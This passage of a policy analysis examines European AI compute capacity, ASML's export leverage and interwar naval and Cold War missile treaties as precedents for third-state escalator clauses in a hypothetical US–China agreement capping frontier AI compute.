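Europe 2031 estimates that Europe, including Britain and Norway, will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. It forecasts almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37 percent in France and 9 percent each in Norway and Germany. This assumes that companies complete most of their announced projects.

Several of the largest projects date from 2025. The table gives their sizes and timetables as developers announced them that year, except for Isambard-AI, which was already running.

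| Site | Owner or developer | Size | Timetable | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, near Paris | MGX of Abu Dhabi, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and Nvidia | Up to 1,400 MW | Construction from late 2026, opening in 2028 | European developers and companies |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale and Aker | 230 MW, 100,000 Nvidia chips | Chips by the end of 2026 | American companies |
| Loughton, near London | Nscale | 50 MW, about 23,000 Blackwell Ultra chips | Early 2027 | Microsoft |
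| Isambard-AI, Bristol | University of Bristol, with government money | 5,448 H100-class chips | Working since 2025 | Researchers |

Fouju would be large enough for frontier training, but an owner rule would count part of it as Emirati because MGX, one of its owners, is an Abu Dhabi investment fund. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, also controls G42.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. They expect gigawatt-scale projects such as France's to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

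### What European developers could train

The European company closest to the frontier is probably Mistral AI, in Paris. It trained the public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its European data centres, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 9,500 H100s. In 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, they could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, a little above the estimate for GPT-4 in 2022. They would need nearly 11 years to complete a training run at the 2026 level.

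Mistral is much less than four years behind in capability, because training methods have improved since GPT-4 and many are public. When it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, it compared the model with open Chinese models that were four or five months old and trailed the best American ones. This suggests that Mistral was then roughly a year behind.

Mistral already has people who train large models, and with Fouju or a large gigafactory it would have enough chips to attempt a frontier run. It would still need far more compute for experiments than it has now. Britain has more of the necessary staff because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but those staff work for an American company.

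### American customers and European rules

Europe's compute is harder to direct towards one project than the Emirates', because 18 EU governments, each with its own budget and users in mind, will jointly buy computing time from the gigafactories. Britain and Norway are outside the EU.

Much of the private capacity serves American firms. Open Future cites a Commission assessment that operators often lease new data centres to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster. The gigafactories may also rely on such customers. Their operators must be under European control and process operational data within the EU, but large global customers can run their own share of the machines without meeting all of those conditions. Under a user rule, that share would count as American.

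The gigafactories will have the user records such a rule depends on, because the tender requires every site to screen its users, including those who rent through an American cloud company. But the tender also requires operators to protect operational data from access under foreign law, so American or Chinese inspectors would need the EU's cooperation to see the records.

The EU also has binding rules for large models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a *systemic risk*. A training run the size of Mistral's would probably exceed that threshold. The developer of a model above it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

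These duties could give the United States and China earlier warning of a European advance if the Commission shared what it learned. But they don't limit how capable a system can be, and the Act exempts systems that governments develop solely for military or national security purposes. Schwab and colleagues also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

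### Pooling compute

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that countries outside the United States and China train models together. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so sharing that large cost saves each country money. Each could then run its own copy at home, on as many chips as its users need. The article cites CERN and Airbus as successful European collaborations. It also cites partners in France and Bristol that are working on ways to train across several sites while each country keeps its own data.

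A European pool can be estimated from the sites described above. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Mistral's training chips come to about 39,000 H100-equivalents. This leaves out the smaller AI factories and private sites whose owners have other customers. Adding the gigafactories, at their minimum sizes, gives the following:

| Pool | H100-equivalents | Time for a run at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| Working sites only | 39,000 | 2.6 years |
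| With the first phase of all seven gigafactories | 259,000 | 145 days |
| With the second phase as well | 639,000 | 59 days |
| Public supercomputers and a third of the first phase | 103,000 | About a year |

The last row is closest to what governments could direct themselves. EU payments cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and if national governments match them, the public share is about a third. That share might be smaller in practice, because the payments also cover software and support. For very large training runs, operators only have to make their best efforts to provide the public share as a single block.

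Even with every chip in the first phase, a pool that started in October 2028 would finish its first frontier run in early 2029. That run would match the frontier only if the United States and China had stopped at the 2026 level, so a freeze would make pooling much more attractive. The article warns that the chance to pool may not last because training costs keep rising, but a freeze would stop the cost of reaching the frontier from rising.

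The sites are also far apart. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes. Sending one full set of updates over a 400-gigabit-per-second link would take 40 seconds. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates at every step, often every few seconds, so they would spend most of their time waiting. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only every few hundred steps. This makes the delay small, but the researchers tested it on models thousands of times smaller than a trillion parameters. A pool would also have to combine different makes of chip.

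Political obstacles may be harder to overcome. Governments would have to agree on who may use the model, where its engineers work and who pays if a partner leaves. ITER, the international fusion reactor that the article also cites as a precedent, is more than a decade behind schedule. Staffing is also difficult. The article notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes Europeans who work for American companies. Partners outside Europe might not add much compute soon either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major working clusters of AI chips in Australia or South Korea in June 2026.

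The pool would depend on American chips too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the gigafactories access to hardware. If Washington had agreed with Beijing to stop third states from passing the frontier, it could ask those companies to withhold the chips. But it would then risk a dispute over the European machines that chip factories need.

### ASML and a limit on chip production

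ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with *extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) light. A laser vaporises tiny drops of tin to produce the light, and mirrors direct it onto a silicon wafer. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States buy these machines for around $200 million each.

If the United States and China agreed to limit the production of AI chips, they could count EUV machines more easily than chips. ASML had shipped roughly 300 of the machines by the end of 2025. Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have about 700 by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of data centres from 2026 onwards. If the number of machines rises steadily, it will average about 500 over the six years, and printing the chips for one gigawatt will take three and a half to four machines a full year. At the Abu Dhabi ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt supports about 1.3 million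 H100-equivalents.

A third state with four EUV machines could therefore print enough chips in a year for a site like Stargate UAE, if it had everything else a factory needs. The machines would cost less than a billion dollars, and their output would be a large exception to a production cap. But building the factory and learning to run it would take years. Japan's Rapidus, founded in 2022 and supported by the government and IBM, was aiming for mass production in 2027. The parties would probably notice such a project long before it made many chips.

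The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export these machines. Without its consent, the parties could stop buying EUV machines themselves, but ASML could keep selling them to factories elsewhere. The Dutch would lose money by cooperating. At $200 million each, the 400 machines that the forecast implies would bring in about $80 billion by 2031. Europe 2031 assumes that half of EUV capacity goes to AI chips, so a complete halt to new AI chip capacity could cost ASML about half of those sales.

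The Dutch could ask for something in return, such as compensation, access to the parties' models or a part in negotiating the agreement. They could also help enforce it. Existing machines need ASML's spare parts and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. Dutch help would give the parties influence over factories that already have the machines, which a ban on new sales would not.

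This leverage belongs mainly to the Netherlands, because national governments decide on export licences. Germany has some as well, because Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers. Europe 2031 describes a scenario in which Europe uses its position in the supply chain to obtain more American chips for its data centres. That would require the Dutch and German governments to use their companies' position to benefit Europe as a whole.

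### American parts in Dutch machines

American components weaken the Dutch position considerably. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, so the US government could stop production by banning exports of that part. It can also claim authority over foreign products that contain American parts or rely on American technology.

Washington's powers were weaker in 2018, when the Dutch first licensed the sale of an EUV machine to China. American officials checked whether the machine had enough American content for US law to cover it, but it reportedly fell below the 25 percent threshold. They lobbied the Dutch government instead, and it let the licence lapse in 2019. In 2023 Washington gave itself the means to act without Dutch cooperation by removing the threshold for some ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had its own controls.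 The Netherlands had introduced such controls a month earlier.

American companies also make many of the other tools used in a chip factory, including machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. A third state that bought EUV machines against Washington's wishes would struggle to equip the rest of its factory.

These powers are better suited to stopping production than to controlling it. If Washington cut off the light source, ASML could not supply Intel or the American factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC either. That would be acceptable if the parties wanted no new chip capacity anywhere, but it would be a poor way to enforce a cap that let American factories expand while others stopped, because the Dutch could refuse to deliver the machines those factories needed. The parties would need Dutch consent more for a selective limit than for a general one.

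China has less influence over ASML than the United States does, and might not want to rely on American pressure to enforce a joint agreement. It is also trying to make the machines itself. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips, and that people close to the project thought it could realistically do so by 2030. If China later sold such machines to other states, Dutch consent would no longer be enough to control who could make advanced chips.

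### What European leaders have said

European leaders have said more about catching up in AI than about a US–China limit. EU leaders held their first AI summit on 13 November 2026, six days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Afterwards Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said European technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU to mobilise billions of euro for AI Gigafactories, Europe’s tech sovereignty* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, wanted Europe to help set global standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The newspaper's account of their remarks does not mention the US–China dialogue, which the EU is not part of.

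The EU has moved closer to Washington on chip supplies. In June it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led group that India joined in February. EconoTimes reports that, as of late October, the EU had received no formal invitation to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July.

The European Parliament has come closer to endorsing a limit. On 12 November it called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, with the EU in a leading role. The call was part of a broader resolution on AI and democracy, which passed by 405 votes to 133. If such an agreement followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty closely and based its cut-off on past training runs, it could put the EU in the same position as India.

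## Naval treaties that let parties build more when a third state did

Between the world wars, the largest naval powers signed treaties limiting their warships. The later treaties contained an *escalator clause*, which let parties exceed their limits when a third state's shipbuilding threatened them. Governments made full use of such a clause only once, against Japan in 1938.

### From a conference to an escalator

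The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. These five countries owned nearly all the world's modern battleships, so the negotiators had little reason to plan for outsiders. Under Article XXI, a party that believed a change of circumstances had affected its security could call a conference to amend the treaty. The other parties had to attend but did not have to agree to anything. The article also required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, according to a reprint at the National Library of New Zealand.

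The London Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused these limits because Italy insisted on matching France, which France would not accept. This left Britain bound by limits that did not apply to two of its neighbours. Article 21, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, allowed Britain, the United States or Japan to exceed its tonnage limits if it judged that an outsider's new construction had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why. They could not refuse, but each could make a proportionate increase in the same category.

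If one party exceeded its limit to answer an outsider, the others could raise theirs in proportion. The limits for heavy cruisers were 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. If Britain had added 10 percent to answer new French cruisers, the United States could have added 18,000 tons and Japan 10,840, even if France threatened neither. Together the three would have added 43,520 tons, about three times the increase Britain thought it needed.

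Britain used the article on a small scale in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap by the end of the year, according to Papers Past's *Over Age Warships*. It had hoped to negotiate instead, but the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, preferred that it invoke the article and reserved America's right to a proportionate amount, according to his telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Japan's share would have been about 28,000 tons of destroyers. Japan decided to keep some extra destroyers and also 15,598 tons of old submarines, a category Britain had not named. The American ambassador in London, Robert Bingham, reported that the British could not tell how Japan had reached its figures, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*. American and Japanese officials were still exchanging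 notes on 30 December, a day before the limits expired, according to the list of documents in the US State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage*.

### Britain's side deal with Germany

By 1935 Germany was a rising naval power outside these treaties. The Treaty of Versailles allowed it only a small fleet and no submarines, but Hitler's government had begun to rearm openly. Britain negotiated with it separately. In an exchange of notes on 18 June 1935 (UK Foreign Office, *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, 1935), Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. Its submarine tonnage could reach 45 percent of the Commonwealth's, or up to 100 percent after Germany gave notice and held a "friendly discussion".

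The 35 percent ratio was meant to be permanent, whatever other countries built. If their construction badly upset the balance, Germany could ask Britain to examine the situation, but it had to keep to the ratio unless Britain agreed to change it. This was stricter than Article 21. But Germany's allowance grew whenever the British fleet did. If Britain added 100,000 tons to face Japan in the Pacific, Germany could add 35,000 tons, enough for another battleship in the North Sea.

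France had no part in the agreement. Hansard (1935), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that a French note of protest reached the British ambassador in Paris on 17 June and the Foreign Office on the 18th, the day Britain signed. *Bigger French Fleet* (Papers Past) reports that a week later the naval committee of the French Chamber of Deputies unanimously declared that the agreement had annulled the Treaty of Versailles and that France was free to build as it saw fit. On 1 July the British government told critics at home that the agreement did not affect any other country's legal rights (Hansard, 1935), but France still had to face the German ships.

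The New Republic's *Britain Veers Toward Germany* pointed out that 35 percent gave Germany near parity with France, which had two coasts to defend. At Washington, France had accepted a third of Britain's battleship tonnage, slightly less than Germany's new share.

Britain had secured a promise from Germany, a rising state, but had no inspectors to check compliance. The battleship *Bismarck*, begun in 1936, was about 6,000 tons over the 35,000 that Germany declared. Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939. A separate American AI deal with the Emirates could cause a similar quarrel with Beijing, especially if it set an allowance for the Emirates that China had not helped negotiate.

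### How Japan's silence raised the battleship limit

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement because the others would not grant it equality. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March. Its terms, given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept those on the size of each ship, and required parties to share the details of a new ship at least four months before starting work on it.

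The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Early that year British diplomats prepared to ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only power opposing 14 inches, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan did not accept, so the limit rose for all parties without anyone having to prove what guns Japan was making.

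Article 25 covered larger ships. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the treaty's limits, any party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to notify the others, and all the parties would then consult and try to keep the increase small. After three months, every party could exceed the limits, including those that had not complained.

By early 1938, members of the British Parliament were asking about reports of 43,000-ton Japanese battleships (Hansard, 1938). On 5 February the three governments sent notes to Tokyo. In its note, Britain asked for assurances by 20 February and warned that it would otherwise assume Japan was exceeding the limits (*Text of Notes*, Manawatu Standard, 1938). Japan refused on 12 February. Its naval circles argued that a weaker navy needed secrecy (*Navy Strength*, Papers Past).

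There was briefly a chance of avoiding escalation when the Japanese ambassador in London asked what assurances would be enough. British officials wanted Japan to declare that it was not building oversized ships and did not intend to build any, disclose its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and give warning of any change. The American diplomat Herschel Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the officials were not hopeful, and nothing came of the inquiry.

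The evidence against Japan was thin. Johnson also reported that France had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. On 8 March Hull (1938) acknowledged in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He thought Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, would be legally safer, although it allowed parties to depart only from their yearly building programmes. He eventually agreed to use Article 25, and in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* he suggested the justification that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain and the United States gave the same reasoning in the notes they published on 1 April.

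The parties then had three months to agree on a new limit, but Hull wanted none. The American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that at a meeting on 12 April the British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, would be better than none. The French feared that without a limit, other European navies would start building larger ships of every kind. Britain preferred 42,000 tons, but in May Hull offered a choice between 45,000 tons and no limit.

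The three governments signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons on 30 June. According to Hansard, the British navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the limit was higher than Britain had wanted and that British ships would stay within 40,000 tons for the present. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day and another with the Soviet Union in July. Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

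### What the increase achieved

The suspicions about Japan were correct. In November 1937 it had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons. The new limit was still at least 15,000 tons below that. Hull had based the limit on American needs, and nobody outside Japan had reliable measurements of the ship.

The clause kept the treaty in force. The parties continued to exchange building plans, and the limits on guns, aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines stayed in place. Without the clause, the United States would probably have abandoned the limit on battleships. But the new battleship limit lasted only 14 months, until Britain suspended the treaty at the outbreak of war.

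The drawback was that the permitted size of battleships rose 29 percent, even for countries that Japan did not threaten. Germany and Italy gained the right to build 45,000-ton ships because of a Japanese program on the other side of the world. In practice the increase did little harm, because war came before these countries could use it. Britain began two 40,000-ton ships in 1939 and never finished them.

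Japanese naval circles warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships in reply. The clause can't have caused Japan's decision to build such ships, since *Yamato* was already under construction, but it did not deter Japan either. The Japanese government declined to answer the notes, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938).

### Writing an escalator clause for compute

An escalator clause makes more sense if the United States and China are worried about a third state gaining a military lead, because building more could help them stay ahead. It makes less sense if they think nobody could control a more advanced system, because a third state's program then gives them no reason to build such a system too. They could still raise the cap on chips and keep the capability of their models frozen, but each party could then break out of the agreement faster.

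The clause would need a trigger the parties can measure. Article 21 relied on a party's own opinion of its security, which leaves too much room for pretext. A compute clause could apply when a third state controls enough connected chips to complete a training run at the frozen frontier within 90 days. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations would require about 420,000 H100-equivalents operating at 40 percent of full speed. If better methods halved the operations needed for the same capability, the trigger would have to fall to about 210,000.

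The trigger should exclude machines that a party's own companies own, operate or use. One more building at Stargate UAE would bring the site above 420,000, but OpenAI is due to use those chips. If they counted towards the trigger, American companies could give the United States the right to add chips at home by building in Abu Dhabi. The 1936 treaty closed a similar loophole by forbidding parties to build oversized ships in their shipyards for anyone, or to transfer their warships to foreign navies.

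Proof would be harder to specify. The parties in 1938 treated a refusal to answer as confirmation, and they happened to be right. A third state might refuse to open its data centres for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or hiding the buildings from enemy missiles. But if the clause required certainty, a state could keep the parties from invoking it by refusing to admit inspectors. The parties could agree beforehand on what evidence is enough, such as chip deliveries and electricity use that both indicate a site above the threshold. The third state could then rebut the evidence by admitting inspectors.

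An agreement also has to specify who judges the evidence against the third state. A party that wants to build more may be too easily convinced. Hull asked for complete freedom on battleship size while admitting that the case against Japan was incomplete. If both parties had to agree, one that was friendly with the third state could block any response. A technical panel with a short deadline is probably the best compromise, though Washington and Beijing would have to agree on its members.

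The size of the increase matters as well. Suppose the United States has a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents and China one of 5 million, and a third state goes a million over the trigger. The table compares three ways to respond:

| Rule | American cap | Chinese cap | Total increase | China's cap as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, as in 1930 | 11 million | 5.5 million | 1.5 million | 50% |
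| Same number of chips for each | 11 million | 6 million | 2 million | 55% |
| No set size, as Article 25 allowed | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Washington would presumably prefer the proportionate rule and Beijing the equal one. Either rule would need a ceiling on how far the caps could rise. If the third state's excess of a million chips grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would reach 6.8 million after two years. An American cap that rose by the same number of chips would be 68 percent above its original level and would constrain little. A ceiling of, say, 20 percent would force the parties to renegotiate before then.

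Neither government is likely to accept a clause that lets only the other build more, so each would need a right to match the other's increase. The clause should limit that right to the same kind of increase, to avoid a repeat of Japan's submarines. If the United States added chips for serving customers, for instance, China should not gain the right to a larger training run.

The increase could also be temporary. If the third state later accepted a limit, the parties could switch off their extra chips, which would give that state something to bargain for. They could not reliably withdraw a model once its files had been copied, so it would be safer to release chips first and permit larger training runs only if the threat continued.

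### Years for a battleship, months for a data centre

The process in 1938 took 145 days, from the notes of 5 February to the protocol of 30 June, less than a tenth of the four years Japan needed to build *Yamato*. The United States still had time to respond. Its first 45,000-ton battleship, *Iowa*, took 32 months to build, so it would have entered service about nine months before *Yamato* if work had started in July 1938. The Americans did not begin building it until June 1940.

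The same 145 days would be far too long for compute, because the full Abu Dhabi cluster could complete seven training runs at the 2026 level in that time. Construction gives more warning, since the first two Abu Dhabi buildings took 18 months, but developers are getting faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A third state that already has the chips could switch them from serving customers to training.

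A compute clause would therefore have to take effect before a site is finished. The 1936 treaty covered ships that an outsider had only authorised, but a similar rule for data centres would let the parties expand in response to announcements that may never be carried out. Orders for chips and grid connections are better evidence that a site will be built. The clause could let the parties prepare buildings and power once an outsider places an order large enough to cross the threshold, and install more chips once that order is delivered.

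They could also prepare while they consult. British officials wanted to do something similar in 1938, invoking the clause at once and using the three months for talks. Consultation over compute might have to be as short as 30 days. That would leave little time to find errors in the evidence, and the other party would already be preparing to match the increase.

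## US–Soviet missile treaties and the forces of Britain, France and China

The nuclear treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed from 1972 onwards limited only their own forces, not those of Britain, France and China. For years the Soviet Union argued that British and French missiles should count toward the American total. The United States later objected that China was building missiles that one of the treaties barred American forces from having.

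### The Soviet claim of May 1972

SALT I, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, included a five-year limit on long-range missile launchers. It allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union 950 on 62. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, accepted that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers. The United States already had 41 with 656. That left nine submarines and 144 launchers, which fits Britain's four submarines and the five that France planned, at 16 launchers each. If the allies built more, Semenov said, the Soviet Union could add the same number. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* reprints his statement with the treaty.

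Only the Soviet side accepted this escalator clause. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied on 24 May that his government did not accept the reasoning, and both negotiators repeated their positions on the day of the signing. The Soviet figures also allowed the United States fewer submarines and launchers than the treaty did. If the United States had used its full treaty allowance while its allies had nine submarines, the Western total would have been 53 submarines and 854 launchers, above the ceiling in the Soviet statement.

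Nobody had to settle the disagreement, because Britain and France had only eight such submarines in service when the five years ended. Soviet officials could also see some of their 240 extra launchers as compensation for the allied submarines, since Semenov had said the agreed numbers "only partially" made up for the Soviet Union's disadvantages at sea. American officials could say that they had conceded nothing about allies. Washington and Beijing could similarly give China a somewhat higher cap without mentioning the Gulf. Such an agreement would be easy to sign, but the two governments would have different ideas of what the extra chips were for, and would probably quarrel as soon as an ally built another campus.

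### Counting British and French missiles

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in five European countries while Washington negotiated with Moscow. When the talks opened in November 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. Moscow proposed instead that each side keep no more than 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with British and French forces counted on the American side. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that this proposal would have prevented any American deployment.

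Later Soviet offers tied the number of SS-20s directly to the allied forces. The table follows them in Bohlen and colleagues' history and in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a US government account:

| Soviet position | British and French forces, by Soviet count | Soviet missiles in Europe | American missiles in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
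| October 1983 | About 420 warheads | About 140, with 420 warheads | None |
| September 1985 | 178 missiles, 530 warheads | About 178, with 534 warheads | None |
| 14 October 1985 | Still counted | Warheads equal to the British, French and American total | 100 to 120, for a limited time |
| 1986, before the Reykjavik summit | Not counted | 100 warheads | 100 warheads |
| Treaty of December 1987 | Not counted | None | None |

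Moscow argued that the British and French weapons were available to NATO and ultimately under American control. The United States replied that the two governments controlled their own weapons and were not taking part in the talks. Soviet negotiators counted both countries' weapons in the same way, although Britain had assigned its submarines to NATO and bought their missiles from the United States, while France had left NATO's military command in 1966 and made its own missiles.

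The Soviet formula would also have let France affect the size of the Soviet force. The Soviet count of allied missiles rose from 162 in 1983 to 178 in 1985. In April 1985 France put a new submarine into service, which the United States had not asked for and could not have stopped. It carried 16 missiles with six warheads each, which accounts for the extra missiles and nearly all the extra warheads in the Soviet count. The submarine would have entitled the Soviet Union to 32 more SS-20s, which carried three warheads each.

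The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany. The deployment was the immediate cause, but the argument over allied forces was one of several that had prevented an agreement for two years.

### Why Moscow dropped the demand

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In Paris that October he offered to negotiate separately with Britain and France and suggested that the talks with Washington could leave out British and French forces. But on 10 October his negotiators again asked for enough SS-20s to match the allied forces, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

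By 1986 Soviet officials were willing to leave out the British and French missiles, but they withdrew this concession after the Reykjavik summit failed that October over American missile defence. They wanted one package covering all nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to *Reykjavik and European Security*, Soviet spokesmen warned that a separate agreement on medium-range missiles would bring back the earlier conditions, including counting British and French forces. Gorbachev dropped the demand for a single package on 28 February 1987 and proposed a separate agreement, as an American participant recalls in an oral history from ADST (2016), an association of former diplomats.

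By then the demand had lost much of its use to Moscow. Before the American missiles arrived, it was an argument against deploying any in Europe, but by the end of 1984, 102 were operational and more were coming. The deployment cannot fully explain why Moscow dropped the demand, because Soviet negotiators kept it for nearly two years after the first missiles were deployed. Gorbachev's rise to power fits the timing better. He doubted that the Soviet economy could afford so many weapons, and he wanted better relations with the West.

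The concession also posed little risk to Soviet security. Bohlen and colleagues call the two countries' long-range forces "strategic insurance" because Soviet intercontinental missiles, if they could deter the United States, could also deter Britain, France and China. The treaty did not touch the Soviet Union's roughly 10,000 long-range warheads, and the 530 warheads Moscow attributed to Britain and France equalled about 5 percent of that number.

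The treaty banned both parties' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

### German missiles with American warheads

Late in the talks, Moscow asked for the removal of the Pershing IA missiles of another American ally, West Germany. The West German air force operated 72 launchers, but the United States controlled the warheads. American negotiators said that a treaty between Washington and Moscow could not cover German missiles. In August 1987, Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the problem by announcing that West Germany would eliminate the missiles in parallel with the treaty.

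Stargate UAE is more like Germany's missiles than like the British or French submarines. G42 probably owns the chips, while OpenAI supplies the models and methods. The Emirates could likewise promise, outside any US–China agreement, that nobody will use the campus for a forbidden training run. But the Emirates could still use the chips if OpenAI left, whereas Germany's launchers had little nuclear use without American warheads. Beijing would therefore want a way to check the promise.

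Under the 1987 treaty, Soviet inspectors needed to enter American missile bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Three days after the treaty was signed, the five governments concluded an agreement with Washington on inspections, and each then exchanged notes with Moscow to authorise them. East Germany and Czechoslovakia did the same for American inspectors. The host countries did not have to join the treaty or limit their own forces. On this model, Abu Dhabi could admit Chinese inspectors to check what OpenAI runs there without bringing its own computing under a US–China agreement.

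### China and the American withdrawal of 2019

Russia was the first to complain that the 1987 treaty left other countries free to build the missiles it banned. Between 2005 and 2007, senior Russian officials suggested that Russia might leave the treaty unless all countries gave up such missiles. Washington initially supported a wider treaty, but no other country offered to join. Bohlen and colleagues note that for most of these countries, missiles of this range were the most important kind. According to American accounts, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s.

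American concern about China grew later. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles. He said about 95 percent of them would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. That is at least 1,900 missiles, compared with the 2,692 that the two parties had destroyed. Many of the Chinese missiles had conventional warheads, but the treaty banned such missiles too.

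President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, naming both Russia and China. The formal notice in February 2019 relied on Russia's violation, which the Obama administration had first made public in 2014. The treaty ended that August. In a speech to the UN Conference on Disarmament, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, again attributed the withdrawal only to Russian violations (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

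Some analysts think China was a more important reason than Russia for the US withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued in 2011 that the United States should leave unless the treaty could include China. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place ground-launched missiles of the range it had banned in Asia. The US Army sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in April 2024. But General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, had told senators in 2017 that the military could meet all its requirements under the treaty because ships and aircraft could carry missiles of the same range.

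Russia's violation was probably the decisive reason the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, because it gave Washington a legal case that its European allies accepted. China's missiles gave the United States less reason to save the treaty. If Russia had complied, the United States could still have withdrawn by declaring that China's build-up threatened its supreme interests, but it would have had much more trouble persuading the Europeans, whom the treaty protected.

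### The end of New START

China's growth played a larger part in the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty, signed in 2010, held each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries used its one permitted five-year extension in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the main limits for another year while the two sides negotiated. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was now "impossible" without China (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

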